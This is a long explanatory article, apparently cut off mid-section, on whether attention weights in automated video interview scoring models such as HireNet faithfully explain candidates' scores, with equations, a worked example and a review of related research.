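# Attention Weights as Explanations of Automated Video Interview Scores

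## How attention-based interview scoring works

In an asynchronous video interview, a job candidate records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Employers use these interviews mainly for first-round screening, when more people apply than recruiters have time to meet. Recruiters can watch the recordings later, and software can score them. Some scoring models compute an attention weight for each moment of an answer, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much that moment counts in the model's calculation. The weights in one answer sum to 1. An attention curve plots these weights over time, and an attention peak is a short stretch where the curve rises well above its surroundings.

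"Attention" here means a kind of weighted average and does not involve awareness. Researchers have proposed showing the curves to recruiters and candidates as a guide to the moments that mattered. Whether the curves suit this purpose depends partly on the mathematics behind them and partly on what the viewer wants to use them for.

### From a recording to a list of numbers

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 field experiment that gives a fair picture of the interview. The researchers recruited over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States and sent most of them to a large commercial interview platform. Applicants there got five standard questions, with a minute to practise and then up to two minutes to record each reply. Because everyone answers the same questions under the same limits, employers can compare recordings directly, and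 developers can collect the thousands of similar examples that a neural network needs.

Hemamou, Felhi and colleagues (2019), in *HireNet*, used such a collection to build a network, also named HireNet, that predicts whether recruiters will consider a candidate hirable. Several of the researchers worked at EASYRECRUE, the French company that supplied the recordings. They designed the network on the assumption that some questions, and some parts of an answer, influence a recruiter's decision more than others. Attention weights let the network represent these differences.

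For video, HireNet uses measurements of the candidate's face instead of the raw images. A program called OpenFace records the position and rotation of the head, the direction of gaze, and the presence and intensity of action units in each frame. Action units are coded facial muscle movements, such as a lip stretch or a blink. Because cameras record at different frame rates, Hemamou and colleagues smoothed the measurements over 0.5-second windows that overlap by 0.25 seconds. A video answer of about 52 seconds thus becomes a sequence of short lists of numbers, one for every quarter of a second.

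A standard set of acoustic measurements represents the voice in each audio frame. Each word in an automatic transcript becomes a vector of 200 numbers that reflects how the word is used in French Wikipedia. Hemamou and colleagues trained separate HireNets on video, voice and words, so one answer can have three attention curves. They also tried combining the three models by joining their final vectors or averaging their scores. The video model's curve then accounts for only one contribution to the combined score.

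### One answer through the network

A recurrent network then processes the time steps in order. At each step it combines the new measurements with a vector carried over from earlier steps, and learned gates set how much of the old vector to keep. HireNet runs one such network forward through the answer and another backward, then joins their two vectors at each step to form the hidden state. Hemamou and colleagues chose two directions because a forward network alone could bias the attention weights towards the end of the answer.

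The hidden state at second 20 may therefore carry information about what the candidate did at second 15 or second 30. HireNet weights these hidden states rather than the frames themselves, although a display lines the weights up with the frames.

A further recurrent network turns the wording of the question into a single vector. Three equations then reduce the whole answer to one vector as well:

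$$u_t^i = \tanh(W_A h_t^i + W_Q q_i + b_Q)$$

$$\alpha_t^i = \frac{\exp(u_p^\top u_t^i)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(u_p^\top u_{t'}^i)}$$

$$a_i = \sum_t \alpha_t^i h_t^i$$

The index $i$ numbers the questions in the interview, and $t$ numbers the time steps in the answer to question $i$. In the first equation, $h_t^i$ is the hidden state at step $t$ and $q_i$ is the vector for the question. $W_A$ and $W_Q$ are learned matrices, $b_Q$ is a learned offset, and $\tanh$ maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The result, $u_t^i$, is a vector that combines information about the moment and the question. This is called "additive" attention because the two are added together. Since $u_t^i$ depends on the question, the same behaviour can get a different weight under a different question.

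The second equation turns those vectors into weights. It first takes the dot product $u_p^\top u_t^i$ of each vector $u_t^i$ with $u_p$, a learned vector that is the same for every candidate. The result is a single number, the step's raw score. The exponential function $\exp$ makes every score positive, and dividing by the total over all steps (indexed by $t'$) makes the results sum to 1. This operation is called softmax, and its output $\alpha_t^i$ is the attention weight. Softmax exaggerates differences between raw scores, so a step whose raw score is 1.4 higher than another's gets about four times the weight. Because the weights sum to 1, one can rise only if others fall.

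In the third equation, the model multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sum $a_i$ is a weighted average of the hidden states and represents the whole answer from here on. Combining many time steps into one vector this way is called attention pooling. If all the weights were equal, $a_i$ would be a plain average, which most earlier interview models used to combine time steps, according to *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020).

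HireNet then repeats the procedure for the interview as a whole. It joins each answer vector to the vector for its question, runs a two-directional recurrent network over the sequence of question-and-answer pairs, and computes one attention weight per question. The job title replaces the question as context, on the reasoning that an interview for a junior sales post might depend more on social skills and one for a senior post more on technical knowledge. The weighted average of the pairs is a single vector $v$ representing the interview. The formula $\tilde{y} = \sigma(W_v v + b_v)$ converts $v$ into the probability that the candidate is hirable, where $W_v$ and $b_v$ are learned and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

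During training, an algorithm adjusts all the learned numbers together so that these probabilities fit the recruiters' verdicts. The training data has no labels for which moments matter. On video, HireNet reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.605 for the hirable class, against 0.528 for a version that used plain averages.

### How large a weight is

Attention weights are small, and their size depends on the length of the answer. The mean video answer in the HireNet data lasted 51.54 seconds, or about 206 steps at one step every 0.25 seconds. If every step counted equally, each would have a weight of 1/206, or about 0.005.

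Suppose a peak lasts four seconds and each of its 16 steps has a weight of about 0.019, four times the uniform weight. The peak holds roughly 31% of the total weight, and the other 190 steps share the remaining 69%. A one-second peak of the same height holds about 8%, but both look equally tall on a chart whose vertical axis is scaled to fit the data.

Comparing weights between answers requires even more care. A weight of 0.01 is about twice the average in a 52-second video answer, but only average in a transcript of 95 words, the typical length in the same data. For their word displays, Hemamou and colleagues multiplied each weight by the number of words in the answer, so that the average is always 1. The curve for one answer also leaves out the weight of the question. With about five questions in an interview, the average question weight is 0.2. A tall peak in the answer to a low-weight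 question may matter less than a flat stretch in the answer to a high-weight one.

### What the label records

The HireNet data came from real job applications. The transcripts cover 7,938 candidates for 475 sales positions, all interviewed in French. Bad lighting, missing sound and other faults made some recordings unusable, and OpenFace could process video for 7,095 candidates, about 509 hours.

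On the platform, recruiters could like, dislike or shortlist a candidate, rate the person on set criteria, or write comments. Hemamou and colleagues reduced this feedback to a hirability label, the human judgement that the model learns to predict. They labelled candidates hirable if recruiters had liked or shortlisted them, and not hirable otherwise. When recruiters disagreed, the majority view determined the label, and a tie counted as hirable. About 45% of candidates were labelled hirable.

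So the label records a recruiter's favourable reaction, not whether the employer hired the candidate or how well the candidate later did the job. A recruiter's reaction is an imperfect guide to job performance. Even a perfect explanation of a HireNet score would explain only a prediction about recruiters, and could not establish that a smile at second 12 makes someone a better salesperson.

The label also applies to the interview as a whole. Recruiters did not mark the moments that swayed them, so attention peaks can't be checked against their marks and need some other kind of test. Much of the method's appeal is that it works without such marks, since annotating hundreds of hours of video by hand would be very expensive.

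### Later designs, and the scorers in use in 2026

HireNet dates from 2019, and most research on attention in interview scoring was published between then and 2021. *Multimodal Hierarchical Attention Neural Network* (Hemamou, Guillon and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version by the same researchers that handles several kinds of input in one network. HirePreter, a 2021 model by Wasifur Rahman and colleagues, assigns attention weights to overlapping segments of the recording. Each weight therefore covers a stretch that a person could watch, but the timing is less precise.

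Other systems learn no weights over time, so there is no attention curve to plot. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which won the interview-performance track of the AVI Challenge 2025 with the most accurate predictions. The competition used recordings of 644 people answering six questions each. For every visual feature, the system keeps only the largest value in any sampled frame. It treats the sound the same way and averages the predictions for the six answers.

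Since then, much of the research has moved to large language models, including models that take in sound and images. *EMMR* (2026) uses one to assess personality from asynchronous interviews. These models are transformers, networks that stack many attention operations in layers. They contain far more attention weights than HireNet, but no single set of them corresponds to the one HireNet uses to average each answer. Some systems make the intermediate results readable instead. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) uses only text and assigns each criterion to a separate language-model agent. In *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes timestamped observations about the candidate's words, voice and behaviour, and a scorer then assigns attention weights to them.

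Commercial products are harder to describe because the leading ones are proprietary, as *OASIS* (2026) notes of HireVue and Vervoe. However, HireVue, a large American vendor, outlines three stages in the AI readiness guide it offers customers in 2026: software transcribes the answer, a language model called RoBERTa converts the transcript into numbers, and a regression model predicts the rating that a trained expert would give on one of 19 competencies. The company states that these scores are not based on facial expression, body language or tone of voice. It stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January, as *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reported. The commercial scorer in the experiment by Avery and colleagues also used only transcripts.

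That is not true of the whole market. *AI辅助面试火爆 算法打分靠谱吗？* (周, 2026), an October report for China National Radio, found that most AI interviews in China are recorded and semi-structured, and that some products also use speaking rate and facial features in the score. HireVue itself sells a conversational "AI Interviewer" whose English proficiency test assesses fluency and pronunciation.

Attention curves over video frames are therefore mainly a feature of research systems, and HireVue's outline of its interview scoring describes nothing that would produce one. But HireVue states that it can use what it calls feature importance analysis to identify which sentences and phrases in a response drove a score. Highlighting a phrase, like highlighting a second of video, implies that it drove the score, so the same tests apply to both.

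### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation identifies what caused the model's output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

If an attention curve peaks while a candidate bites a lip, a recruiter who sees nervousness there may accept the peak as the reason for a low score. But if the score stays the same after the lip-bite is cut from the recording, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A peak while the candidate leans over to adjust the camera looks absurd, but if the score depends on that moment, the curve is faithful and exposes a fault in the model that a more sensible-looking curve would have hidden.

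Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures only its plausibility. Written explanations have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because language models produce fluent text so easily. Wang and colleagues point out that a fluent explanation of an interview score may not match the recording, and may not reflect the evidence that contributed to the score. These failures are separate, because a statement like "the candidate paused for three seconds" can be true even if the pause had no effect on the score.

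Doubts about attention as an explanation are nearly as old as its use in hiring. By September 2019, Hemamou, Felhi and colleagues (2019) had acknowledged in *Slices of Attention in Asynchronous Video Job Interviews* that other researchers questioned whether attention curves are valid explanations. They added that most studies only displayed a few examples of peaks.

The usual way to check faithfulness is a deletion test. The tester removes the highlighted part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. The tester then restores the input and repeats the test, this time removing an equal amount chosen at random. If the highlighted part drove the score, removing it should change the score more than the random removal does. The random comparison is essential because cutting four seconds from anywhere in a short answer may shift the score a little.

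In such a test, the tester has to decide what "removing" a moment means. In a model like HireNet, the tester can set the weights of a peak to zero and leave the hidden states unchanged, but neighbouring hidden states may still carry information about the deleted moment. Cutting the frames themselves avoids this problem, but leaves a jump in the recording, unlike anything in the model's training data. Also, if a candidate smiles ten times, deleting one smile may not change the score even if smiling strongly affects it. A small effect in a deletion test is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it first appears, but it is fairly good evidence for the explanation if deleting highlighted moments changes the score much more than deleting random ones.

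### Five uses of an attention curve

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what it is used for. The two 2019 papers by Hemamou and colleagues suggest five uses for attention displays, with quite different requirements.

- Finding moments to rewatch. A recruiter with forty recordings and one afternoon might start with the peaks. This is the least demanding use. The highlighted seconds have to be more informative than the same number of seconds picked at random, and they can be so even if the curve is a poor account of how the model reached its score.
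- Deciding whether to trust a score. Hemamou and colleagues presented visualisation as a way for recruiters to "validate and trust the model". For this the curve must be faithful. It must also help people tell good scores from bad ones, because a display that makes every score more convincing does harm whenever the score is wrong.
- Advising or answering a candidate. The hope in 2019 was that candidates could locate their strengths and weaknesses in an interview. A rejected candidate wants to know whether a given moment helped or hurt, and whether behaving differently would have changed the result. The height of a peak answers neither question by itself.
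- Auditing for bias. In *Slices of Attention*, Hemamou and colleagues suggested that such models could help recruiters understand their own biases. An auditor has to compare groups of candidates, which a single curve does not allow, and needs a method that will not miss a characteristic present throughout an answer, such as an accent.
- Meeting a legal duty. The same paper cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, as one reason why automatic interview systems need to be interpretable and transparent. Here legislators and courts set the standard, and a display that satisfies researchers may still leave out something that the law entitles a candidate to know.

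## What an attention weight measures mathematically

An attention curve does not show whether a moment raised or lowered the score, or by how much, because both depend on a second number that the model also computes. The algebra is short for a simple model, but real interview models add complications, most of which make the curve harder to interpret.

### Weight times value

Take a model with one answer, one attention pooling layer and a linear output. Like HireNet, it reduces the answer to an average of hidden states $h_t$ with weights $\alpha_t$. The output layer takes the dot product of this average with a learned output vector $w$ and adds a learned offset $b$. The sigmoid function then turns the result, $s$, into a probability. Averaging first and multiplying by $w$ afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order, so

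$$s = w^\top \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t + b, \qquad z_t = w^\top h_t$$

The number $z_t$ is the value of moment $t$. Apart from the offset, it is the score an answer would get if it consisted of that hidden state alone. The moment's contribution to $s$ is $\alpha_t z_t$, its weight times its value. Since a weight can't be negative, the sign of the contribution comes from the value.

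Weights and values depend on different learned vectors. Training adjusts both to reduce the same prediction error. This may well put large weights on moments with extreme values, but the equations don't require it.

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) describes a model of almost exactly this form for medical images. The model cuts a microscope image into patches and encodes each one. Attention pooling combines the encodings, and a single linear unit with a sigmoid gives the probability of disease. The decomposition above is exact for this model, so anyone who can plot its attention weights can also plot each patch's contribution by computing one more dot product per patch.

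### A worked example

Suppose an answer has only three moments, A, B and C, and the offset $b$ is zero. A might be a greeting, B a muddled explanation and C a good example from an earlier job.

| Moment | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score without this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

The contributions add up to −0.24, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.44. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies the candidate as not hirable. The attention curve peaks at A, although A contributes almost nothing. B makes the total negative, and C, the candidate's best moment, has the lowest weight.

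The last column gives the result of deleting a moment and rescaling the other two weights so that they again sum to 1. The moments rank A, B, C by weight; B, C, A by size of contribution; and B, A, C by the change that deletion causes.

A comes second on deletion because it dilutes B. Without A, the weight of B rises from 0.3 to 0.75. In general, deleting moment $k$ and rescaling lowers the score by

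$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(z_k - \bar{z})$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the weighted average of the values, −0.24 in the example. So what counts on deletion is how far a moment's value lies from the average of the answer, not how far it lies from zero. A bland moment in a bad answer helps the candidate. If the tester instead sets the weight to zero and leaves the others alone, the score changes by exactly the contribution, and the order is again B, C, A. A deletion test therefore has to specify which of the two it uses.

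Even signed contributions depend on where the zero point of the values is set. Adding 0.5 to every value and subtracting 0.5 from the offset leaves every possible score unchanged, because the weights sum to 1. But the contributions become 0.36, −0.45 and 0.35, and A now narrowly outranks C. A display of contributions therefore needs a stated zero point, such as the value of an average moment across many candidates.

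The weights can still decide the outcome, even when the attention curve explains it poorly. If all three moments had equal weights, the score would be 0.37 and the probability 0.59, and the same candidate would pass.

### What changes in a real interview model

In the example, each hidden state belongs to one moment, but HireNet's hidden states mix information from different moments, so $z_t$ depends on more than a single quarter-second of video.

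*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of mixing in BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers. The researchers calculated how sensitive each hidden state was to small changes in each input token (a word or part of a word), and expressed the results as shares. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of hidden states depended more on some other token than on their own.

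Those percentages don't carry over to HireNet, which has a different architecture and far fewer layers. In the same experiments, though, most of the information that hidden states took from other tokens came from nearby ones, and a simple linear mapping could still match 93% of the final hidden states to the right input token. If recurrent interview models behave similarly, an attention peak locates a stretch of several seconds fairly well, but a single frame poorly.

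Attention weights are also hard to compare between answers, because softmax weighs each moment only against the rest of the same answer. Adding 5 to every raw score in an answer leaves its weights unchanged. Suppose the same smile gets a raw score of 1.4 in two answers of 206 steps. If all the other steps in the first answer have a raw score of 0, the smile's weight is about 0.019, and a chart of the weights has a peak there. If all the other steps in the second answer also have a raw score of 1.4, the smile's weight is about 0.005, and the chart is flat.

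Hemamou and colleagues rescaled word weights by the length of the answer, which corrects for length but leaves each weight relative to the rest of the answer. Some heatmaps make this problem worse. Ilse and colleagues stretched the weights of each image so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. An interview answer whose weights ranged only from 0.0048 to 0.0050 would then look as uneven as one with a fourfold peak. Comparing two candidates' curves requires at least a common axis in multiples of the uniform weight, and even then the heights show only how a moment compares with the rest of that candidate's answer.

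HireNet's second recurrent network, which runs over the whole interview, has non-linear gates, so the score is no longer an exact sum over moments within the answers. The decomposition still holds for whole questions, with question $i$ contributing its attention weight times the dot product of its hidden state with the output vector $W_v$. But each hidden state also carries information from the other answers, so the effect of a frown in the second answer can depend on what the candidate does in the fourth. An analyst can replace $w$ with the gradient of the score (its local slope) with respect to the answer vector, but the resulting contributions are accurate only for small changes.

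To list the most important words, Hemamou and colleagues multiplied each word's rescaled weight by the square root of its question's rescaled weight. This is a reasonable way to rank words for display, but the product is unsigned and is not part of the model's calculation.

### Different curves, same score

Many attention curves can lead to the same score. In the worked example, weights of 0.10, 0.59 and 0.31 also give −0.24, although A now has the lowest weight instead of the highest. An answer of 206 steps allows far more variation, because the weights still have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the score. That leaves 204 independent directions in which the weights can vary while staying positive.

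Brunner and colleagues proved a stronger result for transformers: alternative weights can preserve a whole vector, not only one score. In BERT, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) outputs a vector built from 64 numbers. A text of more than 65 tokens has too many weights for those numbers to determine. In general, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output vector, and therefore the same prediction, so the weights are called "not identifiable".

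As a remedy, they proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. It equals ordinary attention in short texts but diverges from it as texts get longer. When they removed that part, one large peak in BERT's middle layers, on the marker that separates two passages, disappeared.

How much this weakens attention as an explanation is debatable. A trained model computes one set of weights for a given input, and it may be unable to produce many of the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition that counts only alternatives a head could compute. Other researchers have searched experimentally for alternative weights in trained text models.

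*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) accepts that attention weights are not identifiable but argues that this can be fixed. It holds that a faithful explanation must support a claim of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different". Ordinary weights fail this condition when very different sets of weights give the same result. The paper's "efficient attention" replaces all the equivalent sets with a single set that gives the same output and whose weights still sum to 1.

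Efficient attention can contain negative weights, which makes it harder to read than an ordinary curve. They claim to prove that it never does, but with the three values from the worked example and weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, their projection gives roughly 0.28, −0.13 and 0.85. The uniqueness result still holds, but a recruiter would have to interpret negative attention.

Identifiability is probably a smaller problem for interview displays than the missing sign, because the developer can read the weights directly from the model instead of inferring them from the score. The result does, however, rule out inferring that the candidate got this score because the curve had this particular shape.

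### Adding length, direction and sign

Researchers have proposed several measures that restore part of what the weight omits. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length (norm) of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a short vector adds little to the sum. They tested the measure on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages and found that tokens with little content often had large weights and short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator marker but −0.06 for ordinary words, whose weights therefore gave almost no information about vector length.

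An interview model could do the same with pauses and put large weights on hidden states that contain very little. A norm-based curve would remove these peaks, but it would not distinguish a moment that raised the score from one that lowered it, because a norm is never negative.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction. For an attention output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies, they define the contribution of the token as

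$$c_j = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

A token's contribution to a head's output is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is negative when the vector points away from the output, and the contributions within one head sum to 1. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions. The first token of a text distorts that figure because it typically receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output. With that token excluded, the weight explained 44.9%, and the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83.4%.

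They also ran deletion tests on four language models, excluding the tokens that merely absorb attention. Raw weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. This is good evidence that direction matters in large transformers. For an interview score, though, the relevant direction is that of the output vector $w$, not the pooled vector, so a moment can closely match the rest of the answer and still have a value near zero.

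In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out how attention relates to two attribution methods applied to trained models. They analysed a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, similar to the simple model above except that it can have several heads. For a single head, the gradient of the score with respect to a word has two parts, one from the change in the word's value and one from the change in its attention weight. The second part is proportional to $z_t - \bar{z}$, the same difference that determines the effect of deleting a word in the worked example. Both parts contain the attention weight as a factor, which helps to explain why gradients and attention often correlate in simple models.

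The other method, LIME, deletes random sets of words, records the scores and fits a linear model to them. For long texts, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the LIME coefficient of a word is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t z_t - \alpha_{h,t} z_{h,t})$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder that LIME puts where the word was. LIME thus approximately recovers the contribution, measured against a neutral replacement. If a word has a value of zero, its attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. The result is an approximation for a single layer, and the proof assumes that no word occurs twice, though the formula also fitted real reviews with repeated words. It nevertheless gives a clear reason to prefer these methods to raw weights in models of this type: they take the output layer into account.

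### When a weight does track contribution

Weights rank moments correctly by the size of their contributions if moments with larger weights also have values at least as large in magnitude. To tell from the curve whether a moment raised or lowered the score, a viewer also needs to know that all the sizeable values have the same sign. In the trivial case where every moment has the same value, contributions are exactly proportional to weights, but the weights have no effect on the score.

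Problems with one-sided evidence come closest to meeting these conditions in a useful way. Ilse and colleagues built their method for such problems, in which a collection is positive if it contains at least one positive item. A high weight in a positive collection then usually marks an item that makes it positive. In one experiment, the collections were sets of handwritten digit images, and the positive items were nines. The model learned only from labels on whole collections, yet in a displayed example of 13 digits it gave high weights to all the nines. In another experiment, on 100 images of colon tissue, the model's heatmap largely matched the cells that determined the label.

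Even so, Ilse and colleagues described the weights only as a proxy for item-level scores. The weights must sum to 1 even in a negative collection, which contains no nine, so some digit still gets the largest weight. Ilse and colleagues left for future research what they called repulsion points, items whose presence always makes a collection negative.

Job interviews contain evidence both for and against a candidate. A recruiter may reject someone over a single remark, and an accurate model of that recruiter would need to give the remark a large weight and a strongly negative value. The attention curve shows only the weight, so the remark would look the same as the candidate's best moment. A weight could still be a good guide in a narrower task, such as detecting whether a candidate mentioned a required licence.

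### Pooling that produces signed contributions

Developers can also change the model so that it produces contributions directly. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, did this for images of tissue. They objected that attention scores have no sign, do not distinguish between possible diagnoses, ignore interactions between patches and have a non-linear relation to the prediction. Their alternative, additive pooling, swaps the order of two operations. If $\psi$ is the small network that turns a vector into a score, the two designs are

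$$s_{\text{attention}} = \psi\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big), \qquad s_{\text{additive}} = \sum_i \psi(\alpha_i h_i)$$

In the additive version, every patch gets its own positive or negative score for each diagnosis, and the prediction for a diagnosis is the sum of its patch scores. This change matters when $\psi$ is non-linear. When $\psi$ is only a dot product, as in the worked example with no offset, the two designs are identical.

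Javed and colleagues tested the heatmaps against a pathologist's outlines of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect heatmap, was 0.42 for additive contributions and 0.36 for attention weights from the same model. The improvement is modest, and it concerns plausibility, meaning agreement with an expert. The argument that additive contributions are faithful to the model rests on how they are constructed.

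Additive pooling seems to sacrifice little accuracy. It raised the standard attention model's accuracy from 0.773 to 0.830 on the breast cancer data, a difference of about seven slides out of 129. It also helped slightly on lung cancer and more on kidney cancer. With plain averaging instead of attention, the additive version was less accurate on two of the three datasets. Javed and colleagues reported no error bars, so these figures are better evidence that additive pooling does little harm than that it improves predictions.

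Other drawbacks would matter more in interviews. The final stage of an additive model only sums the contributions of separate moments, so it cannot respond to a combination of them. If a candidate claims at second 10 to have led a project and contradicts this at second 40, the model can register the contradiction only if a hidden state already carries information from both moments. A recurrent network can produce such a state, but the contribution assigned to its time step then reflects other moments too. A developer who wanted moment-level contributions from HireNet would also have to remove or replace its second recurrent network.

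Javed and colleagues also state that additive contributions are proportional to Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. With softmax attention, this can hold only if removing a patch leaves the other weights unchanged. If the model recomputes them, the removal also has the dilution effect that moved A up the ranking in the worked example.

Research on tissue images continued to move away from attention maps in 2025. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially when the later layers are non-linear. It finds that additive pooling gives an exact decomposition, but that the resulting heatmaps offer end users limited insight because they only highlight regions. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide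 Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) responds to similar concerns with a model that bases its predictions on visual concepts people can recognise and adjust. Additive contributions have the same limitation in video interviews. A contribution of −0.6 at second 12 gives the direction and size of an effect, but not whether it came from the candidate's expression, a turn of the head or a change in the lighting.

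## What candidates are doing when attention peaks

An attention peak marks only a time in the recording, so someone has to watch that moment to find out what the candidate was doing. Hemamou and colleagues examined HireNet's peaks in two 2019 papers. The paper that introduced the network contains a handful of examples. *Slices of Attention* compares peaks from thousands of answers with other moments. The second study is far better evidence, and some of its results fit poorly with the examples.

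### The published examples

For video, the HireNet paper shows the attention curve of one answer, with still frames from three peaks. In the first, the candidate is smiling. Hemamou and colleagues suggested that the smile "could be part of a tactic to please the interviewer", which psychologists call deceptive ingratiation. In the other two, the candidate is sucking their lips, which the researchers took as a sign of stress because earlier research had linked it to anxiety.

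In the voice curves, by contrast, the weights were nearly uniform when a candidate's delivery stayed even. They peaked only at disfluencies, such as false starts, filler words and restarted sentences.

Hemamou and colleagues listed the 20 transcript words with the highest attention weights across the data. Many were names of banks and insurers, such as Natixis, Aviva and CNP, or job vocabulary, such as "mortgage" and "tax exemption". They concluded that these words are important for the prediction.

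Hemamou and colleagues also picked one vacancy at random and averaged the question weights of its 40 candidates. The weights varied most in the voice model, which gave more weight to questions 2 and 4, both about the job itself, and less to questions 5 and 6, which tested soft skills. The researchers suggested that this may be because candidates stumble more on questions about the job, or because the voice matters more to first impressions of competence.

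The model supplied only the attention weights. Anyone can check the frame to see that the candidate smiled, but it is a guess that the candidate smiled to please, and nothing in HireNet's data could confirm that intention. It is also a guess that the smile affected the recruiter, and the weight doesn't even show whether the smile raised or lowered the score.

Company names might also appear in the list of words because they help the network identify the vacancy. Candidates for a job at an insurer probably mention that insurer, and recruiters like a larger share of candidates for some vacancies than for others, so identifying the vacancy would help predict the verdict. Hemamou and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut with a baseline that ignores the candidate and predicts the majority verdict for the vacancy. It reached an F1 score of 0.571, against 0.456 for random guessing. HireNet scored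 0.643 on words, so it learned more than the shortcut, but the list can't show how much of the weight on "Aviva" reflects the candidate's knowledge and how much reflects the identity of the employer.

A candidate's pace or pitch over the whole answer can drive the score without producing a peak, so a flat voice curve does not show that voice mattered little. The voice model predicted verdicts better than the video model (F1 of 0.642 against 0.605), although its curves had fewer peaks.

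The HireNet figure is a chosen example, so it shows only that peaks sometimes coincide with behaviour a person would recognise. It doesn't show how often they do, or how many smiles got no peak. Some matches would also occur by chance. If a candidate smiles for 30% of an answer, three moments picked at random will include a smile about two times in three.

### Finding peaks automatically

In *Slices of Attention*, Hemamou and colleagues tried to go beyond examples. They used the same recordings but analyzed only the video of the first question. They explained that candidates present themselves in that answer and that first impressions have a large effect on interview ratings. A preliminary look at the curves had also shown more peaks in video than in voice or words.

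Hemamou and colleagues trained five copies of HireNet, which differed only through the randomness of training. They averaged the five attention curves for each answer to capture what the method generally does, not the quirks of one training run. The averaged curve is not the output of any one model, so a second of an answer that gets a high weight in only two of them can still appear as a modest peak. A recruiter would see a single model's curve, and the researchers did not report how closely the five agreed.

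The method for locating the peaks is adapted from research on self-driving cars. It draws random time points from an answer, each with a probability equal to its weight. If 1,000 points are drawn from a 206-step answer with a four-second peak at four times the uniform weight, each step in the peak receives about 19 points and each of the others between three and four. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then marks the stretches where points lie close together and ignores the rest. The analyst doesn't have to specify in advance how many peaks there are or how long they last, but does have to set how dense a cluster must be. A stricter setting would find fewer peaks.

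Hemamou and colleagues found attention peaks in 403 of the 702 test answers, or 57.4%. They reported peaks in 3,644 answers, or 63.8%, for the training and validation sets together. That percentage seems to leave the validation candidates out of the total, since 3,644 is 57.0% of the 6,393 candidates in the two sets. The real share is therefore probably about 57% throughout.

In the other 43% of first answers, the curve has no peak. Hemamou and colleagues suggested that some candidates do nothing particularly important while answering the first question, but the curve would also be flat if every moment mattered equally. Either way, the display would not save recruiters time with these candidates.

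Most peaks lasted between 0.5 and 4 seconds, which is also how long a facial expression typically lasts. Neither I nor a recruiter would be right to infer much from this match.

The input had already been smoothed over half-second windows, so peaks shorter than that could hardly appear. Leaning towards a keyboard or glancing at notes also takes a second or two.

The highest peaks occurred mostly near the beginning and end of an answer. Hemamou and colleagues compared this to face-to-face conversation, where people signal that they are taking or giving up the turn to speak. HirePreter's weights follow a similar pattern. In an asynchronous interview, though, there is no other speaker. Candidates are starting and stopping a recording at these points, which may involve reaching for a mouse, looking down at a button or waiting for a countdown.

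The network itself could also produce peaks at the edges of a recording. The forward network has no context from other time steps at the first step, and neither does the backward network at the last. Hidden states at the edges therefore differ from the rest whatever the candidate does, and the model could learn to give them large weights. Trimming two seconds from both ends of each recording and running the model again would test this. If the peaks moved to the new edges, they would have little to do with turn-taking.

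### How peaks differ from other moments

Because each hidden state mixes information from several moments, an attention peak at second 12 might have little to do with what happens then. Hemamou and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. From each answer with a peak, they took the tallest peak and four other slices of the same length. They trained two standard classifiers to tell the peak from the other slices using only the facial measurements inside each slice. If the weights depended mainly on distant parts of the answer, the classifiers should have failed.

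The procedure sampled the four comparison slices with probability proportional to 1 minus the attention weight, to avoid the most important moments. If it used the raw weights, this had almost no effect, because 1 minus the weight is about 0.996 for a typical weight and about 0.981 for one in a tall peak. Some comparison slices probably overlapped the peak, but that would have made the task slightly harder, so it doesn't undermine a good result.

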